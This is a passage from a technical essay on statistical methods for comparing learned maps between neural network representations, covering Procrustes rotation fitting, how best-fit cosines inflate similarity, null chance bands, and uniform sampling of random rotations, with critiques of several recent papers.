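The pairs should come from texts that were not used to fit the maps, because reusing those texts can produce a perfect score for two unrelated models. Suppose there are fewer texts than dimensions, and each model's vectors for them are perpendicular to one another and equally long, as random vectors in a high-dimensional space nearly are. Then the Procrustes fit finds a rotation that sends every $a_i$ to its partner $b_i$, even if the two models have nothing in common. Suppose also that the maps from A and B into a third model C are the minimum-norm least-squares maps fitted on the same texts. The map from A sends each $a_i$ to C's vector for that text, the map from B sends each $b_i$ to that same vector, and each map sends everything perpendicular to its inputs to zero. After the rotation, the two maps are the same matrix, so their cosine is 1. A rotation fitted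 on fresh texts would give a cosine near 0 for the same two models.

More texts weaken this effect, but a rotation in 512 dimensions still has 130,816 free parameters that can fit noise. Murphy and Brostow report a Procrustes similarity of 0.77 between language models in late layers. When they shuffled the words, so that the pairing was meaningless, the similarity was still 0.40.

Li and Ni guard against this by fitting the rotation on one half of the test images and measuring on the other. When they repeated their experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, alignment raised the correlation between same-numbered dimensions from 0.005 to 0.902. In the first experiment, the correlation after alignment stayed between 0.807 and 0.817 when they fitted on anything from a quarter to three quarters of the images, so those fits had enough data.

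Centring matters for the rotation as it did for the maps. If the two models' average vectors are long, their product dominates $M$, and the fit turns A's average onto B's whether or not the other directions match. This constrains only one direction, which hardly affects a map spread over hundreds of directions but can ruin the comparison for a map that acts mainly along that one. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, centred pictures and captions separately because the models they studied, such as CLIP, place the two in separate regions of one space. Leaving out the centring barely changed which class a rotated vector matched and mainly affected the cosines between individual vectors.

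Scaling all activations by the same factor doesn't change the fitted rotation. If B's activations are all twice as long as A's, the factor of 2 multiplies every singular value of $M$ and leaves $UV^\top$ unchanged. Scaling each axis separately changes the fit. Li and Ni standardised every dimension, which suited their aim of correlating dimensions one by one, but a rotation for maps in the original coordinates should be estimated from activations in those coordinates.

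### Unequal dimensions and too few pairs

When B's space has more dimensions than A's, the same formula yields a rectangular matrix with $R^\top R = I$. This matrix maps A's space into B's, preserving lengths and angles, and leaves some of B's directions unused. Gupta et al. and Murphy and Brostow both handle unequal dimensions this way.

The unused directions limit the cosine. If A has 768 dimensions and B has 1,024, a rotated map from A reaches three quarters of B's directions at each end. Suppose $W_B$ spreads its squared norm evenly and matches the rotated $W_A$ perfectly within the directions it reaches. The cosine is then $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$ if one end needs a rotation and 0.75 if both do. Moving $W_B$ into A's smaller space would delete the part of $W_B$ that A cannot match, and the cosine would be 1. Because the result depends on which map is moved when the dimensions differ,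 it has to be reported with that choice.

Too few pairs cause a related problem. After centring, $n$ pairs determine the rotation along at most $n-1$ directions. The other singular values of $M$ are zero, so every way of matching the leftover directions fits equally well, and software returns an arbitrary one. Gabriel and colleagues had 128 texts and 2,048 dimensions. With those numbers, an evenly spread map would again have an expected cosine of only about 0.06 with its own copy, even if the fit were perfect in the directions it covers and only one end of the map needed a rotation.

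Murphy and Brostow drop the undetermined directions instead of filling them in. Their fits between language models and image classifiers used 582 to 588 class names, so those rotations cover at most 587 directions. The same approach works for maps, as long as the researcher also reports how much of each map's squared norm lies in the covered directions.

Reports that a few examples are enough to estimate the rotation usually concern an easier task than comparing maps. Gupta and colleagues found that with pictures from 10 to 15 pet breeds, rotated vectors could classify unseen breeds well, and more breeds added little. Telling breeds apart requires only the directions in which breeds differ, whereas the cosine of two maps depends on every direction the maps use.

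### What an inaccurate rotation costs

Let $R_*$ be the true rotation at one end and $\hat R$ the estimate. The error matrix $E = \hat R R_*^\top$ is the identity if the estimate is perfect. A convenient measure of accuracy is its normalised trace,

$$t = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(E)}{d},$$

which is the average cosine between where the estimate sends a direction and where that direction should go. At $t = 0.9$, a typical direction lands about 26 degrees off.

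Suppose the two maps are really the same, so that $W_B = R_{*\text{out}} W_A R_{*\text{in}}^\top$ and the true cosine is 1. With estimated rotations, the comparison gives

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(W_B^\top E_{\text{out}} W_B E_{\text{in}}^\top)}{\|W_B\|_F^2}.$$

Suppose also that the map has no preferred directions: its singular vectors are equally likely to point anywhere, independently of the errors. Averaging over the output directions turns $E_{\text{out}}$ into $t_{\text{out}} I$. Averaging over the input directions turns $W_B^\top W_B$ into $\|W_B\|_F^2/d$ times the identity. What remains is

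$$t_{\text{out}}\, t_{\text{in}}.$$

Two rotations accurate to 0.9 reduce a true cosine of 1 to about 0.81. If the maps share a source or target model, the loss occurs only once and the result is 0.9. A true cosine of $\rho$ shrinks by the same factor, and noise in the maps shrinks it further.

Real errors are uneven, for much the same reason as in the maps. Let B's activations be a rotated copy of A's plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. To a first approximation, the estimated rotation is wrong in the plane of two principal directions by an angle with variance

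$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n(v_j + v_k)},$$

where $v_j$ and $v_k$ are the variances of the activations along the two directions. The angle is large only if both variances are small.

In the 100-dimensional example from the previous section, with 1,000 pairs and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the angle variance for two weak directions is 0.005. Each weak direction can mix with 89 others, which gives a total variance of about 0.45 and an accuracy of 1 minus half of that, or 0.78. The ten strong directions have an accuracy of 0.995. After rotation at both ends, a map would keep 0.99 of its cosine if it used only strong directions and 0.61 if it used only weak ones.

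An exception is when the map's input and output use the same rotation. If $W_B$ is the identity map, then $E W_B E^\top = E E^\top = I, $ so even a completely wrong rotation gives a perfect cosine. A wrong rotation also leaves the identity part of any other map unchanged. Maps between layers of one model often have a large identity part, because each layer adds its output to a copy of its input.

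Although $R_*$ is unknown, one can estimate $t$ by fitting the rotation separately on two halves of the pairs. If the errors of the two fits are independent and have no preferred direction, the normalised trace of $\hat R_1 \hat R_2^\top$ averages $t^2$, so an agreement of 0.81 implies an accuracy of 0.9 for each half. A fit to all the pairs will be somewhat more accurate. This check measures only random error, so two fits can agree perfectly even when no rotation relates the two models well.

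### Is a rotation the right freedom?

A general linear map would bring the pairs closer together than a rotation can, and one argument for allowing it is that later layers can undo any invertible change of coordinates at one layer. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) concludes that a network's function fixes its coordinates only up to an invertible linear map. If so, a cosine depends partly on which of many equivalent coordinate systems training happened to reach.

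If two models did differ by a general linear change of coordinates, a rotation would leave their maps partly misaligned, though the misalignment can be modest. Suppose B's space is A's with half of the axes stretched threefold, and an evenly spread map into a third model has the same effect from either space. The best rotation then gives a cosine of 0.89 instead of 1. Stronger or more uneven stretching would lower the cosine further.

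Murphy and Brostow reply that most current networks do not have this freedom, because their layers normalise what they read. In a language model, the layers communicate through the *residual stream*, a running vector to which each layer adds its output. Before reading the stream, a layer usually rescales it to a fixed length:

$$n(h) = \sqrt d\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}.$$

Suppose one changes coordinates from $h$ to $Mh$ and wants the next linear layer to undo the change. That requires a matrix $L$ with $n(Mh) = L\,n(h)$ for every $h$, or

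$$\frac{Mh}{\|Mh\|} = \frac{Lh}{\|h\|}.$$

The vectors $Lh$ and $Mh$ must point in the same direction for every $h$, so $L$ must be a multiple of $M$. Then $\|Mh\|$ must be a fixed multiple of $\|h\|$, which is true only if $M$ is a rotation times a constant. A stretch along one axis would change the length of some vectors more than others, and no fixed matrix could compensate for that. LayerNorm, a common variant that also subtracts the average coordinate, additionally allows only a shift that this subtraction removes.

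The two arguments apply at different places in a network. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that a change of parameters can leave the residual stream untouched while applying a general linear transformation to the queries and keys. Attention weights tokens using only the dot products of these vectors, so stretching the keys and shrinking the queries to match leaves the weights unchanged. A method that discards stored keys according to their cosine similarity could then keep different tokens in two such versions of the same model. Rotation-aligned cosine is therefore better justified for maps that begin and end in the residual stream than for maps into a key space.

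Even in the residual stream, normalisation does not guarantee that a rotation can match two models. It fixes the angles within each model, but those angles could differ between the models. Murphy and Brostow acknowledge this. They also replaced LayerNorm in a small image model with Dynamic Tanh, which squashes each coordinate instead of dividing by length, and the rotation did no worse relative to the best linear map. They conjecture that models trained on the same world learn the same relations between concepts, so their angles agree. That is plausible, but it comes close to restating the finding, since a rotation relates two sets of vectors exactly when their angles and relative lengths agree.

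The same doubt arises with Li and Ni's classifiers, whose output layer reads the features directly, with no normalisation in between, so the argument for general linear freedom applies in full. A rotation nevertheless raised the correlation to 0.902. The final features are averages of non-negative numbers, which rules out many changes of coordinates, including most rotations. Training also penalised the sum of squared weights. Rotating the features leaves the penalty on the output layer unchanged, while stretching them usually changes it, so training favours some stretched versions of a network over others that compute the same function.

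How much a rotation misses is an empirical question. In Murphy and Brostow's steering tests between language models, the rotation recovered 92% of what the best linear map achieved. They also tried a map that removes A's own covariance, rotates, and then imposes B's:

$$C_B^{1/2}\, R\, C_A^{-1/2}.$$

In late layers this scored 0.77, compared with 0.72 for the plain rotation and 0.78 for the best linear map, so nearly all of the plain rotation's shortfall comes from the models stretching by different amounts along their principal directions. To run the same check, a researcher comparing maps can repeat the alignment with this matrix at each unshared end, using its inverse in place of $R_{\text{in}}^\top$ at the input end, and report both cosines.

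Experiments by Gupta and colleagues support rotations more directly. The group also proved that if two models assign the same similarities between pictures and captions, and certain sets of anchor vectors are linearly independent, then some matrix $A$ relates their picture vectors. When the spaces have equal dimension, $A^{-\top}$, the inverse of $A$ with rows and columns exchanged, relates their caption vectors. These models give every vector length 1, so $A$ must preserve the length of every picture vector. If the pictures are varied enough, which requires at least $d(d+1)/2$ suitable pictures in the domain (131,328 when $d = 512$), $A$ must be a rotation. Rotations are the only invertible matrices for which $A^{-\top} = A$, so the matrix that aligns the pictures also aligns the captions.

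They tested this on three pairs of models: two versions of CLIP trained on different data, CLIP with SigLIP, and CLIP with FLAVA. A rotation fitted on pictures of pets alone raised the cosine between matched picture vectors from near 0 to between 0.8 and 0.9, and it also brought the captions into close agreement. It also worked on Caltech-101, a dataset of everyday objects, without refitting. Unrestricted linear maps and small neural networks matched the pictures more closely than the rotation did, but the captions less well.

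The rotation's success on captions is strong evidence, because the fit never used them. The linear maps' failure is weaker evidence against a general linear relation between the models. If the true relation were a stretch $A$, captions would need $A^{-\top}$, so applying $A$ to them would fail even though the relation was linear. Pictures of pets also don't constrain an unrestricted map in directions they don't cover. These models are also a favourable case, since their training depends on dot products between unit vectors, and most language models' training does not.

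Rotations are also preferable because a chance band requires random draws from the set of allowed alignments. There is a uniform distribution over rotations but not over all invertible matrices, so an analyst who allowed any invertible matrix would have to choose a distribution and defend the choice.

### Are the rotations between real models uniformly random?

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, makes the much stronger claim that rotations between separately trained transformers look like draws from the uniform distribution. The evidence comes from two sets of models. The first set contains toy transformers, each with 104,448 parameters and a 64-dimensional residual stream, trained to track nested brackets. One group of these shared frozen input and output weights, and the other group shared nothing. The second set is nine training runs of Pythia-70m, a small language model with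 512 dimensions.

McCann tested the models with *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few feature directions from a long list. The encoder measures how strongly each feature is present, and the decoder stores each feature's direction. An autoencoder trained on one Pythia run reconstructed another run's activations worse, at most layers, than guessing the average activation. After a Procrustes rotation, it explained 85–99% of the variance.

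That recovery is limited evidence that the features correspond. On the toy models, random Gaussian vectors with the right mean and covariance scored 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.976 to 0.990 for rotated activations. A rotation might therefore score nearly as well by matching only the principal directions and their variances, even if the features did not correspond. As a stricter test, McCann also correlated how strongly each feature fired in two runs on the same text. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44. The rotation clearly recovers shared content, but much disagreement remains.

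The first argument for uniform randomness is that the distance $\|R - I\|_F$ averages 31.99 in Pythia, almost exactly $\sqrt{2d} = 32$. Expanding the square shows how little this establishes:

$$\|R - I\|_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}(2I - R - R^\top) = 2d - 2\operatorname{tr}(R).$$

The distance is close to $\sqrt{2d}$ whenever the trace of $R$ is small compared with $d$. This can happen even when $R$ is not random. For example, a matrix that shifts every coordinate by one place has a trace of 0 and a distance of exactly 32.

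The trace shows departures from a uniformly random rotation more clearly than the distance does. For a uniformly random rotation, the trace averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, whatever the dimension. Pythia's average distance implies a trace of about 0.3, which is consistent with this distribution. The toy models that shared weights had distances from 9.4 to 10.7, slightly below $\sqrt{2d}$, which is 11.31. These distances imply traces from about 7 to 20, far outside the uniform distribution. McCann's post on the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, attributes the gap to the shared weights, which leave only the interior of the network free to rotate. The toy models that shared nothing partly support this explanation. Their distances were 10.80 to 11.25, with traces from 0.7 to 5.7, so some of them also fall well outside the uniform distribution.

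The distance alone was inconclusive, so McCann examined the eigenvalues of $R$. The eigenvalues of a rotation lie on the unit circle, and their positions give the angles through which it turns. McCann used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare Pythia's 28,672 eigenvalues with 5,120 from uniformly random rotations. The gap was 0.0027 and the p-value was 1.000.

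The test assumes independent points, but the eigenvalues of a random rotation repel one another, so they cover the circle more evenly than independent points would. Independent points in samples of these sizes would typically give a gap of about 0.013, five times what McCann found. McCann also tested each of the 56 rotations separately to deal with the dependence, but this does not remove it, because the repulsion occurs within each matrix. All 56 p-values came out near 1.000. They would have been scattered between 0 and 1 if the test's assumptions had held.

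Values so close to 1 mean that the test could hardly have failed. A cyclic shift of the coordinates would also pass, because its eigenvalues are evenly spaced. McCann ruled out near-permutations with a separate check, but the same shift written in another basis keeps its eigenvalues and no longer resembles a permutation. A better test would compute the gap for many simulated random rotations and compare the real rotations' gaps with those. It would also examine the eigenvectors, because the eigenvalues carry no information about them.

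The decoders present a harder problem, because McCann found that they were similar across Pythia runs without any rotation. Matching each decoder direction in one run to its most similar counterpart in another gave average cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 at intermediate layers. If a uniformly random rotation separated the two runs, a feature's direction in one would be random relative to its direction in the other. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, and the best match among 4,096 candidates, the number in an autoencoder with eight features per dimension, would average about 0.16.

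McCann argues that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated coordinates, so decoder similarity measures only half of what an autoencoder does. Matching decoders don't guarantee that an autoencoder works on another model, so the practical advice to test it there is sound. But the explanation doesn't fully account for the numbers. Decoder directions are in the same space as the activations they reconstruct, so if the activations rotate, the directions that represent the same features must rotate with them.

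Both findings could hold if the decoders learned very little. Almost any set of 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions can rebuild almost any vector. If all the autoencoders started from the same random decoder and it barely changed during training, their decoders would match while their encoders adapted to each run. This is a guess, but training the autoencoders from different starting points would easily test it. If it is right, the high decoder cosines are not evidence of shared features.

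There are independent reasons to expect the rotation to be close to uniformly random. Random starting weights usually favour no direction, and plain gradient descent preserves that symmetry. AdamW, the optimiser McCann used for the toy models, breaks it somewhat by rescaling each parameter separately. De Varda and colleagues found a small but consistent advantage for individual axes in larger models, which also suggests that the symmetry is approximate. McCann invites scrutiny of the uniformity claim in particular and notes that nobody has tested it on models above ten billion parameters.

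The rotation-aligned cosine needs only a rotation that maps one model's activations close to the other's on held-out data. The chance band uses uniformly random rotations as a reference for what an uninformative alignment would give. Neither requires training itself to produce uniformly random rotations.

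## Why fitting the rotation to the maps themselves inflates similarity

The *best-fit cosine* is the cosine similarity between two maps under the rotation that makes them agree best. It can be high even for unrelated maps, because a rotation in hundreds of dimensions has enough freedom to line up accidental similarities. It can be computed from the two matrices alone, which makes it tempting when there are no paired activations from which to estimate a rotation.

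### Rotating one end

Suppose $W_A$ maps a third model C into A, and $W_B$ maps C into B. The maps share their input end, so only the output end needs a rotation $R$. The numerator of the cosine is $\operatorname{tr}(R^\top W_B W_A^\top)$, which has the same form as the sum that the Procrustes fit maximises. Its largest value is therefore the sum of the singular values of $W_B W_A^\top$. The sum of a matrix's singular values is its *nuclear norm*, written $\|\cdot\|_*$, and transposing the matrix doesn't change it. The best-fit cosine is

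$$\max_R\, \cos(R\,W_A,\; W_B) = \frac{\|W_A W_B^\top\|_*}{\|W_A\|_F\,\|W_B\|_F}.$$

For maps from A and B into C, which share their output end, $W_A^\top W_B$ takes the place of $W_A W_B^\top$.

Researchers also use this quantity to compare activation matrices with one row per input, where the inputs serve as the shared end. *Geometric Stability* (2026) defines a Procrustes similarity by scaling both matrices to norm 1, rotating one onto the other and subtracting half the remaining squared distance from 1. Expanding the square gives the formula above. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) uses the squared Procrustes distance between normalised matrices, which ranges from 0 to 2 and equals 2 minus twice the best-fit cosine. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) calls the best-fit cosine Normalized Bures Similarity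 and uses its arccosine as a distance. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) points out that the formula still works when A and B have different numbers of dimensions, because the nuclear norm is also defined for rectangular matrices.

Maximising over $R$ discards everything about where a map sends its inputs, leaving only $W_A^\top W_A$. This matrix describes how strongly the map responds to each direction in C and how the responses to different directions overlap. For example, the identity map and the map that reverses every vector have a raw cosine of −1 but a best-fit cosine of 1.

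### Rotating both ends

When one map lies inside A and the other inside B, the search can choose a rotation at each end. Let $a_1 \ge a_2 \ge \dots$ and $b_1 \ge b_2 \ge \dots$ be the singular values of the two maps. Writing each map as a rotation, a stretch and a rotation turns the numerator of the cosine into

$$\sum_{j,k} a_j\, b_k\, p_{jk}\, q_{jk},$$

where $p_{jk}$ and $q_{jk}$ are entries of two rotation matrices that depend on the chosen $R_{\text{out}}$ and $R_{\text{in}}$. Each product $p_{jk}q_{jk}$ is at most $(p_{jk}^2 + q_{jk}^2)/2$. These averages are non-negative and sum to 1 along every row and column, so the total can't exceed what the best one-to-one pairing of the $a$'s with the $b$'s gives. The best pairing matches largest with largest, second largest with second largest, and so on.

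This is von Neumann's trace inequality. Equality holds when the rotations carry one map's singular directions onto the other's, so

$$\max_{R_{\text{out}},\,R_{\text{in}}} \cos(R_{\text{out}} W_A R_{\text{in}}^\top,\; W_B) = \frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}.$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary cosine between the two maps' sorted singular values. It does not depend on either map's input or output directions, so any two rank-one maps score exactly 1.

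The similarity score rises as the search has more freedom to rotate the maps. In the first section's 2×2 example, one matrix has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the other has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). Their raw cosine is 0.91. Fitting a rotation at the output end raises it to $\sqrt{26/30} \approx 0.93$, and fitting rotations at both ends raises it to 0.995.

### What unrelated maps score

Suppose both maps are large $d \times d$ matrices of independent Gaussian noise. Their raw cosine is close to 0. The squared singular values of $W_A W_B^\top/d$ follow a known distribution, the Fuss–Catalan law for a product of two such matrices, whose $n$-th moment is

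$$\frac{1}{2n+1}\binom{3n}{n}.$$

The nuclear norm depends on the average singular value, which is the moment at $n = \tfrac12$. The binomial coefficient is $\tfrac32$ at that point, so the moment is $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac32 = \tfrac34$. Both Frobenius norms are close to $d$, so two matrices of pure noise have a best-fit cosine of about 0.75 when one end rotates. When both ends rotate, the cosine tends to 1, because large Gaussian matrices of the same size have nearly identical lists of singular values.

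Any two orthogonal maps score exactly 1, even when the rotation is fitted at only one end. Their product $W_A W_B^\top$ is also orthogonal, so its $d$ singular values all equal 1 and sum to $d$, which is also the product of the two Frobenius norms. If two models' activations differ by little more than a rotation, the learned map between them will be close to a rotation, and its best-fit cosine with any other such map will be close to 1.

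The same calculations give chance levels for other kinds of map. The values below are for unrelated square maps in 768 dimensions.

| The two maps | One end rotated | Both ends rotated |
|---|---|---|
| both Gaussian noise | 0.75 | about 1 |
| one Gaussian, one orthogonal | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| both orthogonal | 1 | 1 |
| both of rank 64 with equal singular values | 0.25 | 1 |
| both of rank 1 | 0.03 | 1 |

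For rectangular Gaussian maps with one free end, the chance level of the best-fit cosine depends on $p$, the dimension of the free end, and $q$, the dimension of the shared end. It is about $0.85\sqrt{p/q}$ when $q$ is much larger and about $1 - q/(4p)$ when $p$ is much larger. The chance level falls as $q$ grows because one rotation has to match more pairs of vectors at once, so it can fit chance similarities less closely. The threshold for a notable best-fit cosine therefore depends on the maps' dimensions.

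### Refitting in every null draw

The band of cosines from randomly chosen rotations is the wrong comparison for a best-fit score, because the score is the highest cosine over all rotations, while each value in the band comes from a single random rotation. With $d = 768$, the cosine between two unrelated Gaussian maps has a standard deviation of about $1/768 \approx 0.0013$. The best-fit score for such maps is 0.75, about 576 standard deviations above zero, so nearly any pair of maps with many active directions would seem related.

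Each null draw therefore needs its own fitted rotation. For maps from C into A and B, the analyst applies a random rotation $Q$ to the shared input end of $W_A$, recomputes the nuclear norm of $W_A Q W_B^\top$, and repeats. Rotating the output end instead, where the rotation is fitted, would give the same score every time because the refit would undo the random rotation. In high dimensions the refitted scores vary little, so 0.80 can be clearly above chance when unrelated maps score 0.75.

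When rotations on both the input and output sides are fitted to the maps, every random rotation gives the same score, so random rotations can't provide a null distribution. This score can show only that the two maps have similar singular values.

Jasa, Bergmann and colleagues (2025) follow the same principle in *Procrustes Problems on Random Matrices* when they test whether two random graphs have the same underlying structure. They represent each graph's nodes as points, rotate one set of points to match the other as closely as possible, and use the remaining distance as the test statistic. To find out how large that distance gets by chance, they simulate graphs from a fitted model and compute the same optimised statistic on them. They warn that using only an approximate rotation for the real data can inflate its distance, so a threshold based on the best rotation may reject a true match.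 With learned maps, fitting the rotation only to the real pair causes the opposite error, making unrelated maps look alike.

A score above even a refitted null may reflect C's own activations. Ridge regression shrinks both maps along the directions in which C's activations barely vary, so the two maps respond to similar directions in C even if A and B have nothing else in common. A random rotation at the shared end destroys that resemblance, so the null doesn't account for it.

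### Orthogonal matrices and the DOCS objection

Min and Wang prove that standard similarity indices can't tell orthogonal matrices apart. One of their proofs shows that a version of canonical correlation analysis that uses the nuclear norm always gives such matrices a score of 1, and the same argument applies to the best-fit cosine. Their own index, DOCS, keeps the coordinates of one end of the map. For each column of one matrix, it finds the column of the other with the largest absolute cosine, then summarises these maxima in one number. They construct two matrices, each with $m$ orthonormal columns, for which DOCS gives $1/\sqrt m$ and the best-fit cosine is 1.

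Their evidence that real weights are nearly orthogonal is weaker. For each query and output matrix in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they averaged the absolute cosine between different columns, and most averages were lower than that of a slightly perturbed identity matrix. At the model's width of 4,096, this average is about 0.036 for the perturbed identity and about 0.012 for a matrix of independent Gaussian noise. A noise matrix would therefore pass the test too, although it is far from orthogonal and its best-fit chance level is 0.75 rather than 1.

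Min and Wang also attribute a pattern in linear CKA, a widely used similarity index, to orthogonality. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) shows that CKA and the best-fit cosine have the same numerator, except that CKA uses the squared Frobenius norm of the product and the best-fit cosine uses the nuclear norm. When Min and Wang applied CKA to weights from different layers of Llama, many scores fell between 0.78 and 0.80. For two unrelated Gaussian matrices with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, CKA averages about $m/(m+n)$, which is 0.78 for these weights, with their 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns. Matrices with perpendicular rows of equal length would score 1. Computing a chance level would have shown that unrelated noise of this shape produces the same plateau.

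### A test on attention heads

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) applies Procrustes similarity to the weights of GPT-2 small, fitting the rotation to the weights themselves. The model has 144 attention heads, each with four weight matrices that connect the 768-dimensional residual stream to 64 dimensions inside the head. The researchers labelled 36 heads by function, such as attending to the previous token, and asked whether heads with the same function had similar weights.

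The rotation acts on the residual stream, which all heads in the model share. It leaves the 64 internal dimensions fixed, even though their axes differ from head to head. After the best-fit rotation, random Gaussian matrices of this shape have a cosine of about $1 - 64/(4 \times 768) \approx 0.98$, so learned maps can score at most about 0.02 above chance.

The projection kernel keeps the residual stream's coordinates and ignores the choice of axes inside each head. It compares two heads by summing the squared cosines of the principal angles between the 64-dimensional subspaces their weights span. The maximum is 64, and random subspaces average $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$ with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

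For each head class, Yamagiwa and colleagues measured the probability that a pair of heads from the class scores higher than another pair, where chance gives 0.5. Averaged over classes and weight types, Procrustes similarity scored 0.79 in GPT-2 small, close to the kernel's 0.81, but 0.57 against the kernel's 0.87 in BLOOM-560M and 0.56 against 0.78 in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. They gave more weight to precision and recall because same-class pairs are rare, and the kernel scored higher on that measure in all three models.

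Procrustes similarity beat the kernel in one comparison, which ranked pairs of heads by how well one head's output weights matched a later head's value weights. It identified the labelled heads in GPT-2 small with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.43, compared with 0.29 for the kernel. Since the fitted rotation removes information about directions in the residual stream, the score may reflect how unevenly heads stretch their inputs. That can help find unusual heads, but it doesn't show that two heads read or write the same content.

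Even the type of weight pairing closest to the kernel's random baseline had scores with a noticeably different spread. Yamagiwa and colleagues therefore advise caution with significance tests based on that baseline and suggest building one from the observed weights.

### Alignments more flexible than a rotation

A flexible alignment can inflate similarity even on data it was not fitted to. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) made artificial pairs of 64-dimensional representations with known correlations from 0.1 to 0.9. They fitted each alignment on 50,000 points, then used separate test points to measure the cosine between matching displacements, the vectors from one input's representation to another's.

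| Alignment | Average error | Score when the true value is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| rotation | −0.004 | 0.093 |
| rotation, then one scale per dimension | +0.038 | 0.131 |
| any linear map | +0.063 | 0.151 |

The extra 0.063 probably arises because a linear map can shrink dimensions where the two representations match poorly. Overfitting can't explain it with so many points. Suppose two dimensions have equal variance and correlations of 0.2 and 0.8 between the representations. After a rotation, the overall cosine is the mean of the correlations, 0.5. The best linear map multiplies each dimension by its correlation, which gives the better-matched dimension more weight and raises the cosine to the root mean square of the correlations, 0.58. The two cosines are equal only if all dimensions match equally well.

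The rotation's error of −0.004 was measured on points that the fit hadn't used, so it doesn't justify a best-fit cosine. Shang and colleagues tested real models the same way. They reduced each model to 500 dimensions with equal variance, fitted the rotation on 10,000 matched items and scored it on 10,000 others. Displacements in different language models had an average cosine of 0.73, whereas randomly initialised networks scored near zero. If Shang and colleagues had scored the items used in the fit, even unrelated representations would have reached about $0.85\sqrt{500/10000} \approx 0.19$.

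### When a best-fit score is still useful

Sometimes the rotation can only be fitted to the maps themselves, for example when a laboratory publishes the fitted matrices without the models, or when the two models accept no common inputs. If the maps share an input or output space, a best-fit cosine can still show whether they respond to similar directions in that space, provided the rotation is also refitted for each draw in the null. If they share neither space, the score compares only their singular values, and reporting those directly is clearer.

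When paired activations exist, the best-fit cosine is an upper limit on the rotation-aligned cosine. Suppose the rotation-aligned cosine is 0.05 and unrelated maps have a best-fit cosine of 0.75. If the real maps' best-fit cosine is 0.76, even the best rotation matches them little better than it would match unrelated maps. If it is 0.98, some rotation nearly matches the maps, but the rotation estimated from the activations is a different one. More activation pairs might improve the estimate, but the maps might also be close to rotations themselves, in which case 0.98 is weak evidence that they are similar.

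In maps from C into A and B, each column shows where one of C's axes goes, so the researcher can also fit the rotation on some columns and compute the cosine on the rest. Unrelated Gaussian maps then score about 0 on average, but identical maps score too low because the fitted columns don't determine the whole rotation. For evenly spread square maps that differ only by a rotation, fitting on half of the columns gives a cosine of about 0.5, and fitting on nine tenths gives about 0.9. Repeating the nine-tenths fit with a different tenth held out each time scores every column once.

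With maps for several tasks or layers, one can fit a single pair of rotations on some of them and test it on the others. This makes a search over both ends meaningful, because two rotations that must serve many maps at once can't match each map's singular directions separately. (There is no simple formula for the pair, but one can hold one rotation fixed, solve for the other and alternate.)

The held-out maps must differ enough from the fitted ones. If a held-out layer is nearly a copy of a fitted one in both models, it will repeat the accidental matches from the fit, and the score will again be too high. Min and Wang found that neighbouring layers of language models tend to have similar weights. In Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, layer 9 also closely resembled layer 25, layer 10 resembled layer 26, and so on, as if the developers had copied a block of layers.

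## Building the chance band from random rotations

To build the chance band, a researcher leaves both fitted maps as they are and changes only the rotations:

1. Compute the rotation-aligned cosine with the estimated rotations.
2. Draw a Haar-random rotation for each end that needed an estimate. An end that the maps share keeps the identity.
3. Recompute the cosine with the random rotations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the edges of the band.

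The random rotations preserve the estimation noise in both maps, so the researcher doesn't need to model it separately. If B's space has more dimensions than A's, the researcher draws a Haar-random rotation of B's space and keeps only as many columns as A's space has dimensions.

### Drawing a rotation uniformly

Mezzadri's *How to generate random matrices from the classical compact groups* gives a short recipe for turning a matrix of random numbers into a rotation. The first step is to fill a $d \times d$ matrix $Z$ with independent standard normal numbers. The second is to compute its QR decomposition $Z = QT$, where $Q$ is orthogonal and $T$ (usually written $R$) has only zeros below its diagonal. The last is to flip the sign of every column of $Q$ whose matching diagonal entry in $T$ is negative.

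Multiplying $Z$ by any fixed rotation $U$ leaves its distribution unchanged, because the joint distribution of independent normal numbers is the same in every direction. If each matrix has only one factorisation and $Z = QT$, then $UZ$ must factor as $(UQ)T$, so $UQ$ has the same distribution as $Q$. $Q$ must therefore be uniform, since only the uniform distribution is unchanged by every fixed rotation.

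The sign flips make the factorisation unique. Without them, one could reverse the signs of a column of $Q$ and the matching row of $T$ and still get $Z$. Standard software sets these signs to limit rounding error, so an uncorrected $Q$ is not uniformly distributed. Mezzadri's formulas imply that its top-left entry is never positive, whereas in a uniform draw that entry is positive half the time.

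Mezzadri demonstrated the effect with 10,000 complex $50 \times 50$ matrices. The eigenvalues of the uncorrected matrices were unevenly distributed around the unit circle, while those of the corrected matrices matched the theory. Changing software doesn't help, because the common packages rely on much the same routines. Uncorrected signs can shift the centre of a chance band away from zero, particularly when the maps are close to the identity.

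Each full draw takes on the order of $d^3$ operations. *Sampling the eigenvalues of random orthogonal and unitary matrices* (2020) describes a method by Stewart that roughly halves this number by not computing the factorisation explicitly. The reduction is much larger when $W_A$ has low rank $k$, because only $k$ columns of the random rotation affect the cosine, so factoring a $d \times k$ matrix is enough.

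### From draws to a p-value

Suppose that $b$ of the $N$ random cosines are at least as large as the real one. The p-value is then

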